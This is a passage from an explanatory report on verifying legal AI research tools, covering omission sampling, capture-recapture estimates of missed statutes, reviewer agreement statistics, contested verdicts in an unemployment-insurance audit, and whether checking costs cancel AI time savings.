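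The smaller sample would be enough for most purposes. Forty hidden provisions would lower STARA's corrected recall from 0.89 to about 0.85 and its accuracy from 92% to just under 90%. Eight hidden provisions would barely change either figure.

Some of the 806 answers are more likely to be wrong than others, and a checker can sample these more heavily, as long as the final estimate gives each group its proper weight. On part-time work, STARA found three states that the department had missed, and the department listed many that STARA missed. Since both searches missed states on this question, a state that neither listed may well have a provision too. A checker could also sample Michigan more heavily, because the key has nine gaps there.

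### Searching again without the answer

A second search by someone who hasn't seen the tool's answer works best if it uses a different method. If the tool filtered by keyword, the researcher could start from the code's table of contents or the agency's handbook, because another keyword search would probably miss the same oddly worded provisions. Drozdov and colleagues needed about four attorney-hours to write and review each question and its reference materials. Such work is slow, so a second search usually has to be limited to a sample or to the answers that matter most.

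It takes less work to list what a complete answer should contain before reading the tool's answer. For a question about benefits, the list might include the definitions, exceptions, effective dates, and any regulations or court decisions. The reader then looks for each item instead of asking whether anything seems to be missing.

The evidence comes from medicine and concerns AI reviewers rather than people. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from clinical notes and asked language models to score both versions. Across eight reviewer setups, the models scored the incomplete note lower in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers added or altered a fact instead, the models scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs.

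Detection improved when the model listed the facts in the doctor-patient conversation and checked the note for each one. But the more sensitive of two such methods still flagged only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the intact ones. Checking a legal answer is harder because no transcript contains everything the answer should cover.

### Do different tools miss different things?

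Comparing several tools is useful only if their mistakes differ. One LaborBench question asks whether a state has an alternative base period. States usually check whether a claimant earned enough to qualify in the first four of the last five completed calendar quarters. An alternative base period lets a claimant who falls short qualify on other quarters, typically the four most recent.

| Source | States named | Of the department's 38 | Valid addition |
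|---|---|---|---|
| Labor Department | 38 | 38 | – |
| STARA | 37 | 35 | Missouri |
| Lexis+ AI | 19 | 15 | Missouri |
| Westlaw AI | 49 | 37 | Missouri |

(The count for Westlaw AI is uncertain. Afane and colleagues say that it found Missouri, but they also list twelve other states as errors, which would bring its total to 50.)

STARA missed Arizona, Nevada and Wisconsin. Westlaw AI found all three, but it also answered "yes" for almost every other state, and missed only South Dakota. A checker who reread every state where Westlaw AI disagreed with a "no" from STARA would therefore reread all of STARA's negative answers, which the checker could do without Westlaw AI.

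The question about voluntary payments that lower an employer's tax rate is a better test. The department listed 28 states, and STARA and Westlaw AI each found 24 of them. Both missed New York and Michigan. STARA also missed Louisiana and New Mexico, while Westlaw AI missed Kansas and West Virginia, so combining the two tools gives 26 of the 28 states. Lexis+ AI found only eight states, all among those 26.

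If the two tools' misses were unrelated, the expected number of states missed by both would be about 0.6, but both tools missed two of the same states. That much overlap would happen by chance about one time in twelve, so it is only weak evidence that the tools tend to miss the same laws. The overlap does show that three tools can all miss the same law.

### Estimating what both searches missed

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then seeing what share of a second catch has marks. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (Webster and Kemp, 2012) applies this method, called capture-recapture, to two people searching for the same items. The more their lists overlap, the fewer items they have probably both missed.

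Afane and colleagues don't make such an estimate, but their counts for the alternative base period allow one. The department listed 38 states and STARA found 36 valid ones, with 35 on both lists. STARA therefore found 35/38, or 92%, of the states that the department knew about. If it found the same share of all the states with such a provision, its 36 states are 92% of the total:

- estimated total = 38 × 36 / 35 ≈ 39.1
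- already known = 38 + 36 − 35 = 39

The estimate implies that the two searches together missed almost nothing. Webster and Kemp recommend an adjusted formula that adds one to each search's count of items that the other missed. It gives (3 + 1) × (1 + 1) / 35, or about 0.23 missed states, with a standard deviation of about 0.5.

Both formulas assume that every provision is equally easy to find and that one search's success doesn't affect the other's. Suppose both searches missed five more states because those states describe their alternative base period in unusual words. The true total is then 44, but the counts of 38, 36 and 35 don't change, so the estimate is still 39.1. Webster and Kemp warn that the method fails most dramatically in this situation, and they treat the result as a lower bound when some items are harder to find than others.

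Both searches could miss a state like Wyoming. Its statute defines the usual base period and then allows "any other twelve (12) month period specified by commission regulation". STARA answered "yes" on that basis. Afane and colleagues counted this as an error because they had no evidence of a regulation that creates an alternative for people whose wages are too low. They don't say whether they searched for one.

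More searches don't necessarily solve the problem. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) extends the method to several reviewers by counting how many of them found each item. If many items appear on only one list, others are probably missing from every list. All 39 known states with an alternative base period are on at least two of the four lists, so Chao's estimator would estimate that none were missed. But the lists overlap this much partly because Westlaw AI named nearly every state.

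The method can be tested on the voluntary payments question by checking the two tools against the department's list. STARA and Westlaw AI each found 24 of the listed states, and 22 of these were the same, so they found 26 between them. The simple formula estimates a total of 24 × 24 / 22, or 26.2, which implies that the tools missed about 0.2 of a state. They actually missed at least two, New York and Michigan.

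A low estimate of missed states is a poor reason to stop searching, but a higher one can help a checker decide where to search next. On self-employment assistance, the department listed ten states and STARA found fourteen valid ones, with nine in common. The adjusted formula gives (1 + 1) × (5 + 1) / 9, or about 1.3 missed states. This estimate is very uncertain, but a checker with time to search again on only one of the two questions should choose self-employment programs rather than alternative base periods.

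## How often do reviewers agree, and what divides them?

Samples and second searches are reliable only if the reviewers judge the answers against the law reliably. In two tests that measured agreement, trained readers gave the same verdict on whether an AI-generated legal answer was correct about 77% to 88% of the time. They agreed on relevance little more than half the time. Some disagreements come from careless reading or a vague question, and others from law that can be interpreted in more than one way.

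### The Stanford agreement test

Magesh and colleagues divided the grading among three people, with one person grading each answer. A fourth person then regraded a random sample of 48 answers, spread across the tools and types of question, using only the written grading rules. This person hadn't seen the earlier labels or discussed the work with the other three. The final labels (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated) matched for 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%).

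Two people who assign labels at random will sometimes match by luck. Cohen's kappa removes that share:

- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each reader uses each label. If both readers use the three labels for 45%, 35% and 20% of answers, they will match by luck on 0.45² + 0.35² + 0.20², or about 37%, of them. Magesh and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77 without the chance agreement, but rearranging the formula gives it:

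- chance agreement = (0.854 − 0.77) / (1 − 0.77) ≈ 0.37

The two readers would have agreed about 37% of the time by chance. They achieved 49 of the remaining 63 percentage points, which gives a kappa of about 0.78. By a common rule of thumb, a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 is "substantial".

Because the sample is only 48, the 95% confidence interval around the 85.4% agreement rate is wide, from roughly 73% to 93%. If chance agreement stays at 0.37, kappa could be anywhere from about 0.57 to 0.89, so the true level of agreement could be mediocre or excellent.

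At a rate of 7 disagreements in 48, a second reader would change about 30 of the 202 labels for each tool. Whether that matters depends on the gap between the tools and the direction of the changes. Westlaw's tool hallucinated on 33% of questions and Lexis+ AI on 17%, a gap of about 32 answers. A second reader would close that gap only if the changes went heavily against Lexis+ AI. A gap of two or three percentage points is about five answers, and ordinary disagreement could easily reverse it.

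The disagreements might also mostly involve one tool's answers. Westlaw's were the longest, which gave two readers more to disagree about, but the sample has too few answers from each tool to test this.

The researchers later checked every hallucination coding again, and the results barely changed. Ask Practical Law AI's accuracy, for example, rose from 19% to 20%. This suggests that there were few careless coding errors. However, if the researchers reread only the answers already labeled as hallucinated, the recheck could have lowered a tool's hallucination rate but not raised it.

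### Readers can agree and both be wrong

If each answer has one right label, at least one reader is wrong in every disagreement. The seven disagreements therefore mean that at least seven of the 96 verdicts (7%) are wrong. There could be more, because both readers may have made the same mistake on any of the other 41 answers.

One Westlaw answer shows how that could happen. The question was about the equity clean-up doctrine, which allows a court hearing an equitable claim to decide related legal claims as well. Westlaw stated the rule and cited it properly, but then added, without a citation, that the rule doesn't apply if the facts behind the equitable claim aren't proven. Magesh and colleagues traced that sentence to a search result below the answer, a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on this point. They suspect that the software hides citations to cases that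 Westlaw has flagged as bad law.

Two reviewers who check only the citations would agree that this answer passes. If one of them also checks the uncited sentence against the law, they will disagree, and their disagreement will be the only sign that something is wrong.

Readers can also check an answer against an opinion that was later overruled. Westlaw's answer attributed to the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit a ruling that taking the interest on certain client trust accounts automatically counts as a taking of property. A three-judge panel had ruled this way, but the full court overruled it. Someone who read only the panel's opinion would find text that supports the answer word for word.

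### When 96% agreement is worth nothing

Kappa is most useful when one answer is much more common than the other. Take the earlier example of two readers who agree that 48 of fifty states lack a provision and disagree about the other two. If the same reader answers "yes" both times, the formula gives:

- observed agreement = 48 / 50 = 0.96
- chance agreement = (0.04 × 0) + (0.96 × 1.00) = 0.96
- kappa = (0.96 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96) = 0

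The two readers differed on only two states, but their kappa was zero because those were the only states where either of them found anything.

Different measures of agreement can give very different impressions of the same ratings. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues, 2025) compared automated ratings of legal search results at Bloomberg Law with human ratings on a four-point scale. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model since replaced, gave the same rating as the human reviewers 56% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.35, while Gwet's AC2 was 0.78.

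Pradhan and colleagues prefer AC2 because it is less sensitive to lopsided ratings, but that probably explains only part of the difference. Ordinary kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as a complete miss, while their version of AC2 gives it most of the credit. Krippendorff's alpha, which can also give credit for near misses, was already 0.70, though they consider it misleading for lopsided ratings. A reader who sees only "agreement of 0.78" can't tell whether the raters usually matched or were usually one point apart, so a published test should also give the plain percentage agreement and the full table of who chose what.

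### Does it help to split the answer up?

Two lawyers may notice the same small mistake in a long answer and disagree only about how much it should count. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), who worked at Amazon Web Services and the legal AI company Robin AI, tried to avoid this by splitting each answer into "legal data points", single pieces of information that a lawyer can judge separately.

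Lawyers reviewed 150 AI-generated answers to questions about twelve contracts. In the manual version, two lawyers each rated the whole answer on separate five-point scales for correctness and relevance. In the other version, software first split the answer into points, then the lawyers labeled each point correct, incorrect or irrelevant and added any important point that was missing. In this version, correctness was the share of correct points among those labeled correct or incorrect, and relevance combined precision and recall.

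The published agreement rates appear to be plain percentages rather than kappas, because they match whole numbers of answers (11 of 19 for one contract, for example). Adding up the contracts gives these totals:

| Same score from both lawyers | Whole answer | Split answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 115 of 150 (77%) | 132 of 150 (88%) |
| Relevance | 80 of 150 (53%) | 81 of 150 (54%) |

Splitting the answers into single points seems to have helped lawyers agree on correctness. Agreement rose for eight of the twelve contracts, stayed the same for three and fell for one. It may have risen partly because a lawyer who labels a single point no longer has to decide between "mostly correct" and "completely correct".

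Still, 88% is less impressive than it sounds. Enguehard and colleagues write that their answers are typically fully correct more than 90% of the time. Two readers who each gave full marks to a random 90% of answers would agree on at least 81% of them. Against that background, 88% agreement corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.37. (The 77% for whole answers is lower than this chance level, so at least one lawyer must have marked more harshly.)

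Relevance barely changed, and one of the paper's examples suggests why. The answer to "What are the payment terms?" gives a 45-day deadline for paying invoices unless an order form provides otherwise. The example evaluation labels the point about order forms irrelevant, but a lawyer whose client has signed one would probably call it the most important part of the answer. The evaluation also counts the supplier's right to suspend services for late payment as missing, although another lawyer could reasonably treat that as a separate question. Splitting the answer shows where two lawyers disagree, but they still have to judge what the client needs to know.

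Giving both lawyers the same list of points from an answer can also produce false agreement, because neither will judge a point that is missing from the list. In an error analysis on other contracts, 41 of 212 errors were points in the answer that the software had left out of its evaluation.

Checking answers against statutes is likely to be harder. These lawyers had the whole contract in front of them, while a reviewer checking an answer about state law also has to decide whether the cited section is the one that governs.

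### Readers agree on citations more than on exceptions

Research on labeling legal texts shows which parts of a law divide readers. For *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation* (2024), eight paid law students completed more than ten rounds of training, then worked in groups of two or three to mark features of 200 provisions from EU regulations. The students then learned where they had disagreed, but not what the others had marked, and could revise their work.

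| Feature | First reading | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| References to other law | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Quantities | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Text of definitions | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Exceptions | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| The rule that an exception limits | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Which rule ranks above another | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| The consequence in an "if–then" rule | 0.59 | 0.57 |

(The first three rows are Cohen's kappa for two readers. The others are Krippendorff's alpha for three.)

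The students agreed closely on references and numbers, which are easy to see on the page. They agreed less on definitions and exceptions, which most often make a plausible legal answer wrong. The agreement rate for a whole project can therefore be high because most of its items are easy.

The revision round also helps to separate oversights from real differences. Agreement on exceptions rose from 0.61 to 0.79 once the students knew where to look again, so many of the first disagreements were probably oversights. Agreement on consequences fell slightly. One student removed 49 markings in that category while another added 100. Each knew that somebody disagreed but not in which direction, so two students could both change their markings and still disagree.

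The same study cites *I beg to differ* (Braun, 2023), which reviewed 29 publications on legal datasets and found an average Cohen's kappa of 0.76. The Stanford result of 0.77 is therefore typical for this kind of work, though kappas from different tasks aren't strictly comparable.

### Borderline verdicts in the unemployment audit

Afane and colleagues publish no agreement figure for their own reviewers, but they explain enough verdicts to show where careful people could differ. Here are seven of them:

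| State and question | What the statute provides, by their account | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Vermont: do extended benefits require total wages of 1.5 times the highest quarter? | That test for benefit years beginning between January 1988 and March 1993, and a different one since | No |
| Wyoming: is there an alternative base period? | The state's commission may specify another twelve-month period by regulation | No |
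| Missouri: is there an alternative base period? | An "alternate base period", with contingent provisions tied to a 2009 federal law | Yes |
| Texas: is there an alternative base period? | An earlier period for people whom illness or injury kept from working | No |
| Utah: does the state waive overpayments caused by agency error? | The agency can't recover its legal fees and costs, but the person must repay the benefits | No |
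| Colorado: can a claimant look only for part-time work? | Yes, with medical documentation of an impairment that prevents full-time work | Yes |
| Colorado: does the state ignore pensions unconnected to recent work? | Benefits fall only for pensions to which a recent ("base period") employer contributed | Yes |

**Expired rules.** Vermont's code still contains an expired test, and the test that replaced it is in the next paragraph. Afane and colleagues blame a vague question for similar disputes over expired formulas in Michigan and Indiana, but they don't raise that doubt about Vermont. "No" is the better answer for all three states because the questions about what a state does are written in the present tense, though a historian or someone handling a very old claim might want expired rules included. An instruction to count only rules that apply to a benefit year starting on the cut-off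 date would remove the dispute.

One could answer "yes" for Wyoming because the commission has the authority to create an alternative. On the self-employment question, Afane and colleagues accepted California and Washington because those states had authorizing laws, even though neither had an active program. It seems consistent to treat Wyoming the same way.

One argument for "no" is that an alternative base period has to help people whose wages in the usual period are too low, whereas Wyoming's wording would also let the commission change the period for everyone, without a second chance to qualify. Another is that the Labor Department's method for the self-employment question expressly includes authorizing laws. "No" is the more persuasive answer, but "not shown by the statute" would be more accurate, because the commission's regulations could settle the question.

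Missouri raises the same problem in reverse. Its statute names the alternate base period and defines it as the four most recently completed quarters, which is good evidence for a "yes". But if the conditions tied to the federal law have failed or lapsed, no claimant can use the alternate period. In explaining the verdict, Afane and colleagues don't say whether the conditions are met. STARA and Lexis+ AI both cited this section for their "yes", so their agreement adds little evidence.

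A team could count what the statute sets out, which makes Missouri a "yes" whatever happened to the conditions. Or it could count what a claimant can use today, in which case someone has to look beyond the cited section to be certain of either state's answer.

Reviewers can disagree about whether a narrow exception counts as a "yes." Colorado gets a "yes" for part-time work because the audit counts medical exceptions, as well as exceptions for people who have usually worked part time. The argument against this is that most people would take "part-time work search is acceptable" to mean that anyone may look for part-time work. The National Employment Law Project, a workers' advocacy group, found that in 2015 ten jurisdictions, including Washington, D.C., had broad rules that treated part-time and full-time workers alike, and another twenty made an exception for people with a history of part-time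 work. The correct number of "yes" answers could therefore be 10 or 30, depending on whether the narrower exceptions count, before adding any medical exceptions.

Texas also has a rule for people with medical problems, but the verdict there is "no" because the Labor Department lists "extended" base periods, which reach further back for people who were ill or injured, separately from "alternative" ones. The verdict is consistent with the department's tables, but a reader who had only the question could not have guessed that distinction. Lexis+ AI described the Texas rule much as the audit does and was still marked wrong.

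Utah's statute requires repayment regardless of fault, but the state gives up its legal fees when the agency caused the overpayment. A generous reviewer could call that a partial waiver, though this reading is weak because the question is about the overpayment itself. A more serious doubt is whether this is the right section. The printed passage refers to public assistance fraud and medical benefits, so it may cover welfare payments rather than unemployment insurance. If so, two reviewers could argue at length about a provision that doesn't govern the question.

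Reviewers can disagree about whether an implied rule is enough. Colorado's pension statute reduces benefits only for pensions to which a base period employer contributed. The audit infers that pensions from earlier employers are excluded, though the statute doesn't expressly exclude them. Lawyers often reason this way, and the inference is sound. But the question about deducting food stamp debts required explicit authorization, and a reviewer who applied that standard to pensions would answer "no". Sixteen of the gaps in the answer key concern this pension question, so one unstated choice about implied rules could affect many verdicts.

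### A Connecticut statute under a Colorado caption

Afane and colleagues illustrate the part-time work verdict with a statute captioned as Colorado's § 8-73-108, but the text appears to come from Connecticut. Its wording matches FindLaw's copy of § 31-235(c) of the Connecticut General Statutes, and its history note begins with "1949 Rev., S. 7507", as does the note in another copy, *Conn. Gen. Stat. § 31-235*. A form for doctors published by the State of Connecticut (2025) describes the same exception and dates it to October 2006.

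The Colorado verdict may still be right despite the mix-up. The audit's description cites a subsection number, (4)(o)(I), that isn't in the printed passage, so the researchers probably read the right text and pasted in the wrong one. But Connecticut's rule has two conditions that the description of Colorado's rule doesn't mention: the impairment must be chronic or likely to be long-term or permanent, and the claimant must show that the limit on hours doesn't effectively remove them from the labor force.

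A checker would have to read § 8-73-108 in Colorado's code to confirm the verdict. Two reviewers who relied on the printed passage, which concerns Connecticut, might agree completely without having checked Colorado law.

### Vague questions and unsettled law

A clearer question would have prevented most of these disputes. Magesh and colleagues clarified some of their harder questions, which concern points on which federal appeals courts disagree. One asks whether employers must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult, and specifies the Sixth Circuit. Because it names the circuit, there is only one body of precedent to read, and a correct answer doesn't have to explain the disagreement between the courts.

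Some questions stay open however carefully a team words them. Magesh and colleagues point out that there may be no set of documents that definitively answers a new or indeterminate legal question. For example, California can waive overpayments on grounds of "equity and good conscience". If the question is whether it waives overpayments caused by the agency's own mistake, one reviewer might answer "yes" because collecting the money seems unfair, while another might answer "no" because the section doesn't list agency error as a ground.

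The team can write a rule that only listed grounds count. Both reviewers will then agree on "no", but the law will be as uncertain as before. A Californian who was overpaid because of an agency error will still need to know how the department, and the judges who review its decisions, apply "equity and good conscience". A label set by a coding rule may therefore be a poor guide to what happens to a claimant.

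To find the source of a disagreement, both reviewers can agree on what the question means and then reread the text. If the disagreement disappears, the rule or a reviewer's reading was at fault. If both can still point to words that support their view, the team should look for a court decision or agency guidance. If there is none, the disagreement shows that the law is unclear on that point.

### Should reviewers have to agree?

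The teams behind every legal dataset Braun reviewed had removed all traces of disagreement between annotators, and their publications often gave little information about how the initial labels became the final answer key. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2023) note in *From Dissonance to Insights* that earlier work on explaining the outcomes of court cases relied on annotations by a single expert, even though lawyers are known to disagree about the facts of a case.

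There are good reasons to require a single verdict. Reviewers catch mistakes when they discuss their answers, and a user who asks whether a state has a provision usually wants a yes or a no. Keeping every disagreement would also make careless mistakes look like reasonable legal opinions. For example, Vermont could be recorded as "contested" only because one reviewer overlooked its replacement test.

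But when both readings are defensible, forcing reviewers to agree on one means that a tool is marked wrong for choosing the other. In a meeting, the more senior reviewer may also prevail for reasons unrelated to the statute. Telling reviewers where they disagree without revealing the other verdict, as the EU project did, reduces the pressure to defer.

The best approach is probably to discuss first and keep whatever disagreement survives. Each answer in the key can then be "yes", "no" or "contested", and the tool's score becomes a range. As an invented example, suppose a second reader of STARA's 181 apparent false positives had disputed 20 of the 135 gaps in the answer key and 20 of the 44 reasoning errors. With the earlier estimate of 573 correct "yes" answers, precision would be:

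- every disputed answer counts against STARA: (573 + 115) / 754 ≈ 0.91
- every disputed answer counts for STARA: (573 + 155) / 754 ≈ 0.97

The published score of 0.94 is inside this range. Reporting it as "between 0.91 and 0.97" would be almost as easy to read and would show how much of the score depends on the reviewers' judgment. A lawyer would also know which 40 answers to look at more closely.

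### When the vendor objects

The vendor responses that Magesh and colleagues record don't dispute individual verdicts, though a company whose product does badly could do so. LexisNexis restated its promise more narrowly, and Thomson Reuters belatedly gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool.

Testing Westlaw's tool as well was fair to Thomson Reuters, but it didn't clearly improve the company's results. The tool was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated about twice as often.

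For Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (2024), testers put election questions to several models through their application programming interfaces (APIs), the connections that software developers use. A Meta spokesperson said that this made the analysis "meaningless" because the public would not use Llama 2, a model for developers, to ask about elections. Proof News acknowledged that the chatbot versions might perform better or worse, but replied that many apps are built on APIs, so voters may be using the same models without knowing it.

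Both sides have a point, but they are talking about different users. AlgorithmWatch, which used APIs to test some models before state elections, warned that the results may give only limited insight into what ordinary chatbot users see. A chatbot may add its own instructions or settings, which can change the answers. Calling API results "meaningless" goes too far, and so does reporting them as a chatbot's error rate.

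Objections about the standard of judgment are harder to resolve. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (May 2026) reported on a Forum AI study of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, but 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. A company could accept the 36% figure and reject the 90% figure without disputing any facts, because people disagree much more about bias and good sources than about the date of an election.

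A dispute over the interface is easier to settle with data. The tester can ask a random sample of the questions again in the product that the public uses and report how many answers change. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, 12 of 24 answers changed, so the effect of how questions are entered can be large even within one product. Publishing every question, answer and verdict, as Magesh and colleagues promised to do, would also let a vendor identify the verdicts it considers wrong.

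## What does checking cost, and does it cancel the time AI saves?

Vendors sell legal AI tools largely on the time they save, but second readers, fresh searches and adjudication all take time. Whether checking cancels the saving depends on how long it takes to verify an answer compared with working it out from scratch. In an experiment on debt collection cases, reviewers who received AI recommendations with quotations from the case file were faster and more accurate than reviewers without them. Statutory research is harder to judge, because no published study appears to have timed lawyers checking AI answers against the law.

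### What people have measured

The Labor Department's lawyers need more than six months to prepare each edition of their comparison of state unemployment laws. Six lawyers working on it full time for six months, at 160 hours a month each, would spend 5,760 hours, or roughly an hour and a half for each of the 3,700 answers in LaborBench. The true figure is probably lower, since the lawyers may have other duties and the publication contains more than LaborBench took from it.

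STARA needs about 20 minutes to answer a batch of five questions for one state, according to Afane and colleagues. That gives these times for fifty states:

- five questions: 20 minutes × 50 ≈ 16.7 hours
- one question: 16.7 / 5 ≈ 3.3 hours
- one question, with four tasks running at once: 3.3 / 4 hours ≈ 50 minutes

These are machine hours, and nobody has yet read the resulting answers. The saving over the department's six months is surely substantial, as Afane and colleagues say, but they don't report how long they spent reading the law behind STARA's 181 apparent false positives. They say only that such analysis can be time-consuming and that a full review of Westlaw AI's 596 would have been "prohibitive". If we assume ten minutes for each, reviewing the 181 would take about 30 hours and the 596 about 99.

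Ten minutes may not be enough to check a Westlaw AI answer. When asked whether Alabama can deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, STARA correctly answered "yes" and cited one section of the code. Westlaw AI was also right, but it added provisions that didn't affect the result, and a reader would have to read them to find that out.

Stray citations add even more checking time when the answer is wrong. A reader can accept a "yes" after finding one provision that supports it, but must read every cited provision to reject it, as with the four that Westlaw AI cited for Alaska.

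Studies of AI in legal work usually time the whole task. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with upper-level law students and two AI tools from 2024. Productivity rose by 50% to 130% on five of six tasks, but these figures don't show how much time the students spent checking.

Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes a later trial with about 100 students, in which AI improved their work on synthesizing legal materials by 50% to 70%. Students with AI took 61 minutes on average, and those without it took 70. In a discussion on Leiter Reports (2026), one of the researchers said they had no way of knowing how that time was divided between reading and writing.

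Vendors' figures often leave out the time spent checking. Alexander (2026), a Thomson Reuters vice president, writes that the company's CoCounsel Legal finished each of 50 complex tasks in under eight minutes, compared with an estimated six hours for a lawyer. By those figures, the software is about 45 times faster. If a lawyer then spent an hour checking each result, each task would take about 68 minutes, which is about five times faster than a lawyer working without the software.

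*GDPval* (2025), an OpenAI test of AI models on work from many occupations, does include a measured checking time. Experts took 109 minutes on average to assess a model's work, on tasks that take a professional about 404 minutes. The calculation assumes that someone reviews every result and redoes the whole task if the model's version is worse than a professional's, which happened 61% of the time with GPT-5:

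- time with AI = model time + review time + (share redone × time to do the task)
- GPT-5: 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes
- speed-up: 404 / 360 ≈ 1.12

If no one had needed to review or redo its work, GPT-5 would have been 90 times faster than the professional. Newer models fail less often, but Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that review time alone limits the speed-up to 3.6 times. A larger speed-up would also require people to check faster.

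### A formula for double reading

The cost of checking a large set of answers depends on five quantities:

- *n*, the number of answers
- *t*, the minutes per reading
- *r*, the share of answers that two people read
- *d*, the share of those on which the two readers disagree
- *a*, the minutes needed to settle each disagreement

Total minutes = n·t·(1 + r) + n·r·d·a

The first term covers reading and the second covers adjudication. For example, suppose reviewers check the 1,647 questions in the unemployment insurance audit, with ten minutes per reading, a disagreement rate of 15%, and 15 minutes per adjudication. Neither time comes from the audit. The 15% is close to the disagreement rate in the Stanford agreement test.

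| Plan | Reading | Adjudication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader only | 275 hours | None | 275 hours |
| Second reader for 20% | 329 hours | 12 hours | 342 hours |
| Second reader for everything | 549 hours | 62 hours | 611 hours |

(The hours don't all add up exactly because of rounding.)

Reading takes up most of the time spent on checking. If two people read every answer, halving the time per reading would save about 275 hours, while halving the disagreement rate would save only 31. So it's usually better to spend money on making each answer quicker to read, for example with software that opens the cited sentence next to the question, than on reducing disagreement.

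Adjudication takes more working time if several people attend. When a supervisor meets both readers for 15 minutes, as in Temple University's procedure, the meeting takes 45 minutes across the three people, and the total for full double reading rises to about 734 hours. The formula also leaves out training, writing the rules, and rereading old answers after a rule changes.

Ten minutes per reading is a guess, and there is only one measured figure to compare it with. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), law student research assistants checked debt collection files of about 55 pages against a fixed list of legal requirements, and took 14.1 minutes per file on average. Three people read each of the 188 files, which comes to about 133 hours.

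Afane and colleagues don't report a second reading of STARA's 181 apparent false positives, with adjudication of disagreements. Using the same formula and assumptions as above, this would add about 37 hours, or roughly one person's working week. That seems reasonable, since the corrected score of 92% depends on the reviewers' verdicts on those items.

### What lawyers have to verify

Two of the American Bar Association's (ABA) Model Rules of conduct bear on citations, Rule 1.1, on competence, and Rule 3.3, on honesty toward courts. Verma (2026) writes in *Is this Citation on Point?* that these rules require American lawyers to verify before filing that each cited authority supports the claim it accompanies. Clicking a link to see whether the case exists doesn't meet that duty.

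The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), which applies professional conduct rules to generative AI, says the right amount of verification depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer can verify less when earlier testing of the tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams objects that nobody has published the error rates for each task that a lawyer would need to make this judgment. Lawyers therefore have to check everything, accept a risk of unknown size, or test the tool themselves.

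A useful test of an AI tool requires more results than most lawyers would expect. Even if ten results in a row are correct, the tool's true error rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Lijo calculates that showing an error rate below 0.85% with the same confidence takes 352 correct results in a row, all on the same kind of task. Few lawyers could run such a test, and an update to the model might make the results obsolete.

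Williams lists five options for a lawyer who finds verification too burdensome: decline the task, do it without the tool, use the tool only for the parts that are easy to verify, verify everything anyway, or verify what she can and accept the remaining risk. All five are compatible with the lawyer's duties, though some could leave her liable. A written verification policy isn't enough by itself. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers filed documents with invented material.

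### The verification-value paradox

In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, argues that lawyers' professional duties require checking that uses up most of what AI saves. He starts from the premise that AI models have no built-in connection to the facts and that users can't see how a model reached its answer. He also takes it that lawyers' duties to act with honesty and integrity, and not to mislead a court, come before convenience. He concludes that a lawyer has to check AI output manually, and that any gain in efficiency brings a "correspondingly greater imperative" to do so.

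Austin (2026), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, a short blog post, gives the idea as an equation:

- net value of AI = efficiency gains − verification costs

Yuvaraj argues that, in most cases, the value AI adds won't justify the cost of verifying its output. Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* quotes his definitions, in which efficiency gains include savings in time, salaries and other resources, and verification costs cover manual checks for accuracy, completeness and relevance.

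He is more cautious in a commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), where he calls the paradox a hypothesis and says that lawyers may still have reason to use AI in some contexts. He also gives an example from outside law, in which the consulting firm Deloitte had to refund part of its fee for a report to the Australian government that allegedly contained AI-generated mistakes.

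The equation is hard to dispute, because it only subtracts costs from gains. The argument depends on the word "correspondingly", which the premises don't support. They show that a lawyer must check the output, but not that checking takes longer when the tool saves more time. For example, a tool that saves ten hours may produce two pages that someone can verify in one hour.

In Above the Law's example, an AI tool does research that would take a lawyer ten hours and returns 25 case citations. The article suggests that checking them could take eight hours or more, which is at least 19 minutes per case. But a lawyer doing the research by hand would also have to read the cases she relied on, so the original ten hours already include much of that reading. AI can save the time spent finding cases and writing about them, but it adds time spent checking cases that turn out to be irrelevant or invented.

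Yuvaraj's argument is strongest on completeness. If the lawyer has to search again for cases the tool missed, she may repeat most of the ten hours, and the tool's net value will be close to zero.

### The critique on Slaw

*GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox*, an article in the Canadian online legal magazine Slaw, rejects the idea of a paradox. Its main criticism is that Yuvaraj has no time-and-motion data, meaning measurements of how long each step of the work takes. That criticism is fair, but the article gives no timings either. It mentions a study of law firms and says that a first draft of perhaps 60% quality saves meaningful time, even with verification.

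The article also argues that verification has always been the lawyer's job, because lawyers already check junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that AI only moves them from writing to editing. But it also says that many litigators copy citations from old templates without reading the cases. AI adds little checking for lawyers who have always verified their sources, but for those who haven't, checking AI output properly will be a new cost to their firms, even though the duty is old.

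Whether AI still saves time after checking depends partly on what it is compared with. AI with full checking may well take less time than research that meets a lawyer's duties, but it may look slow next to research by someone who copies citations from an old brief.

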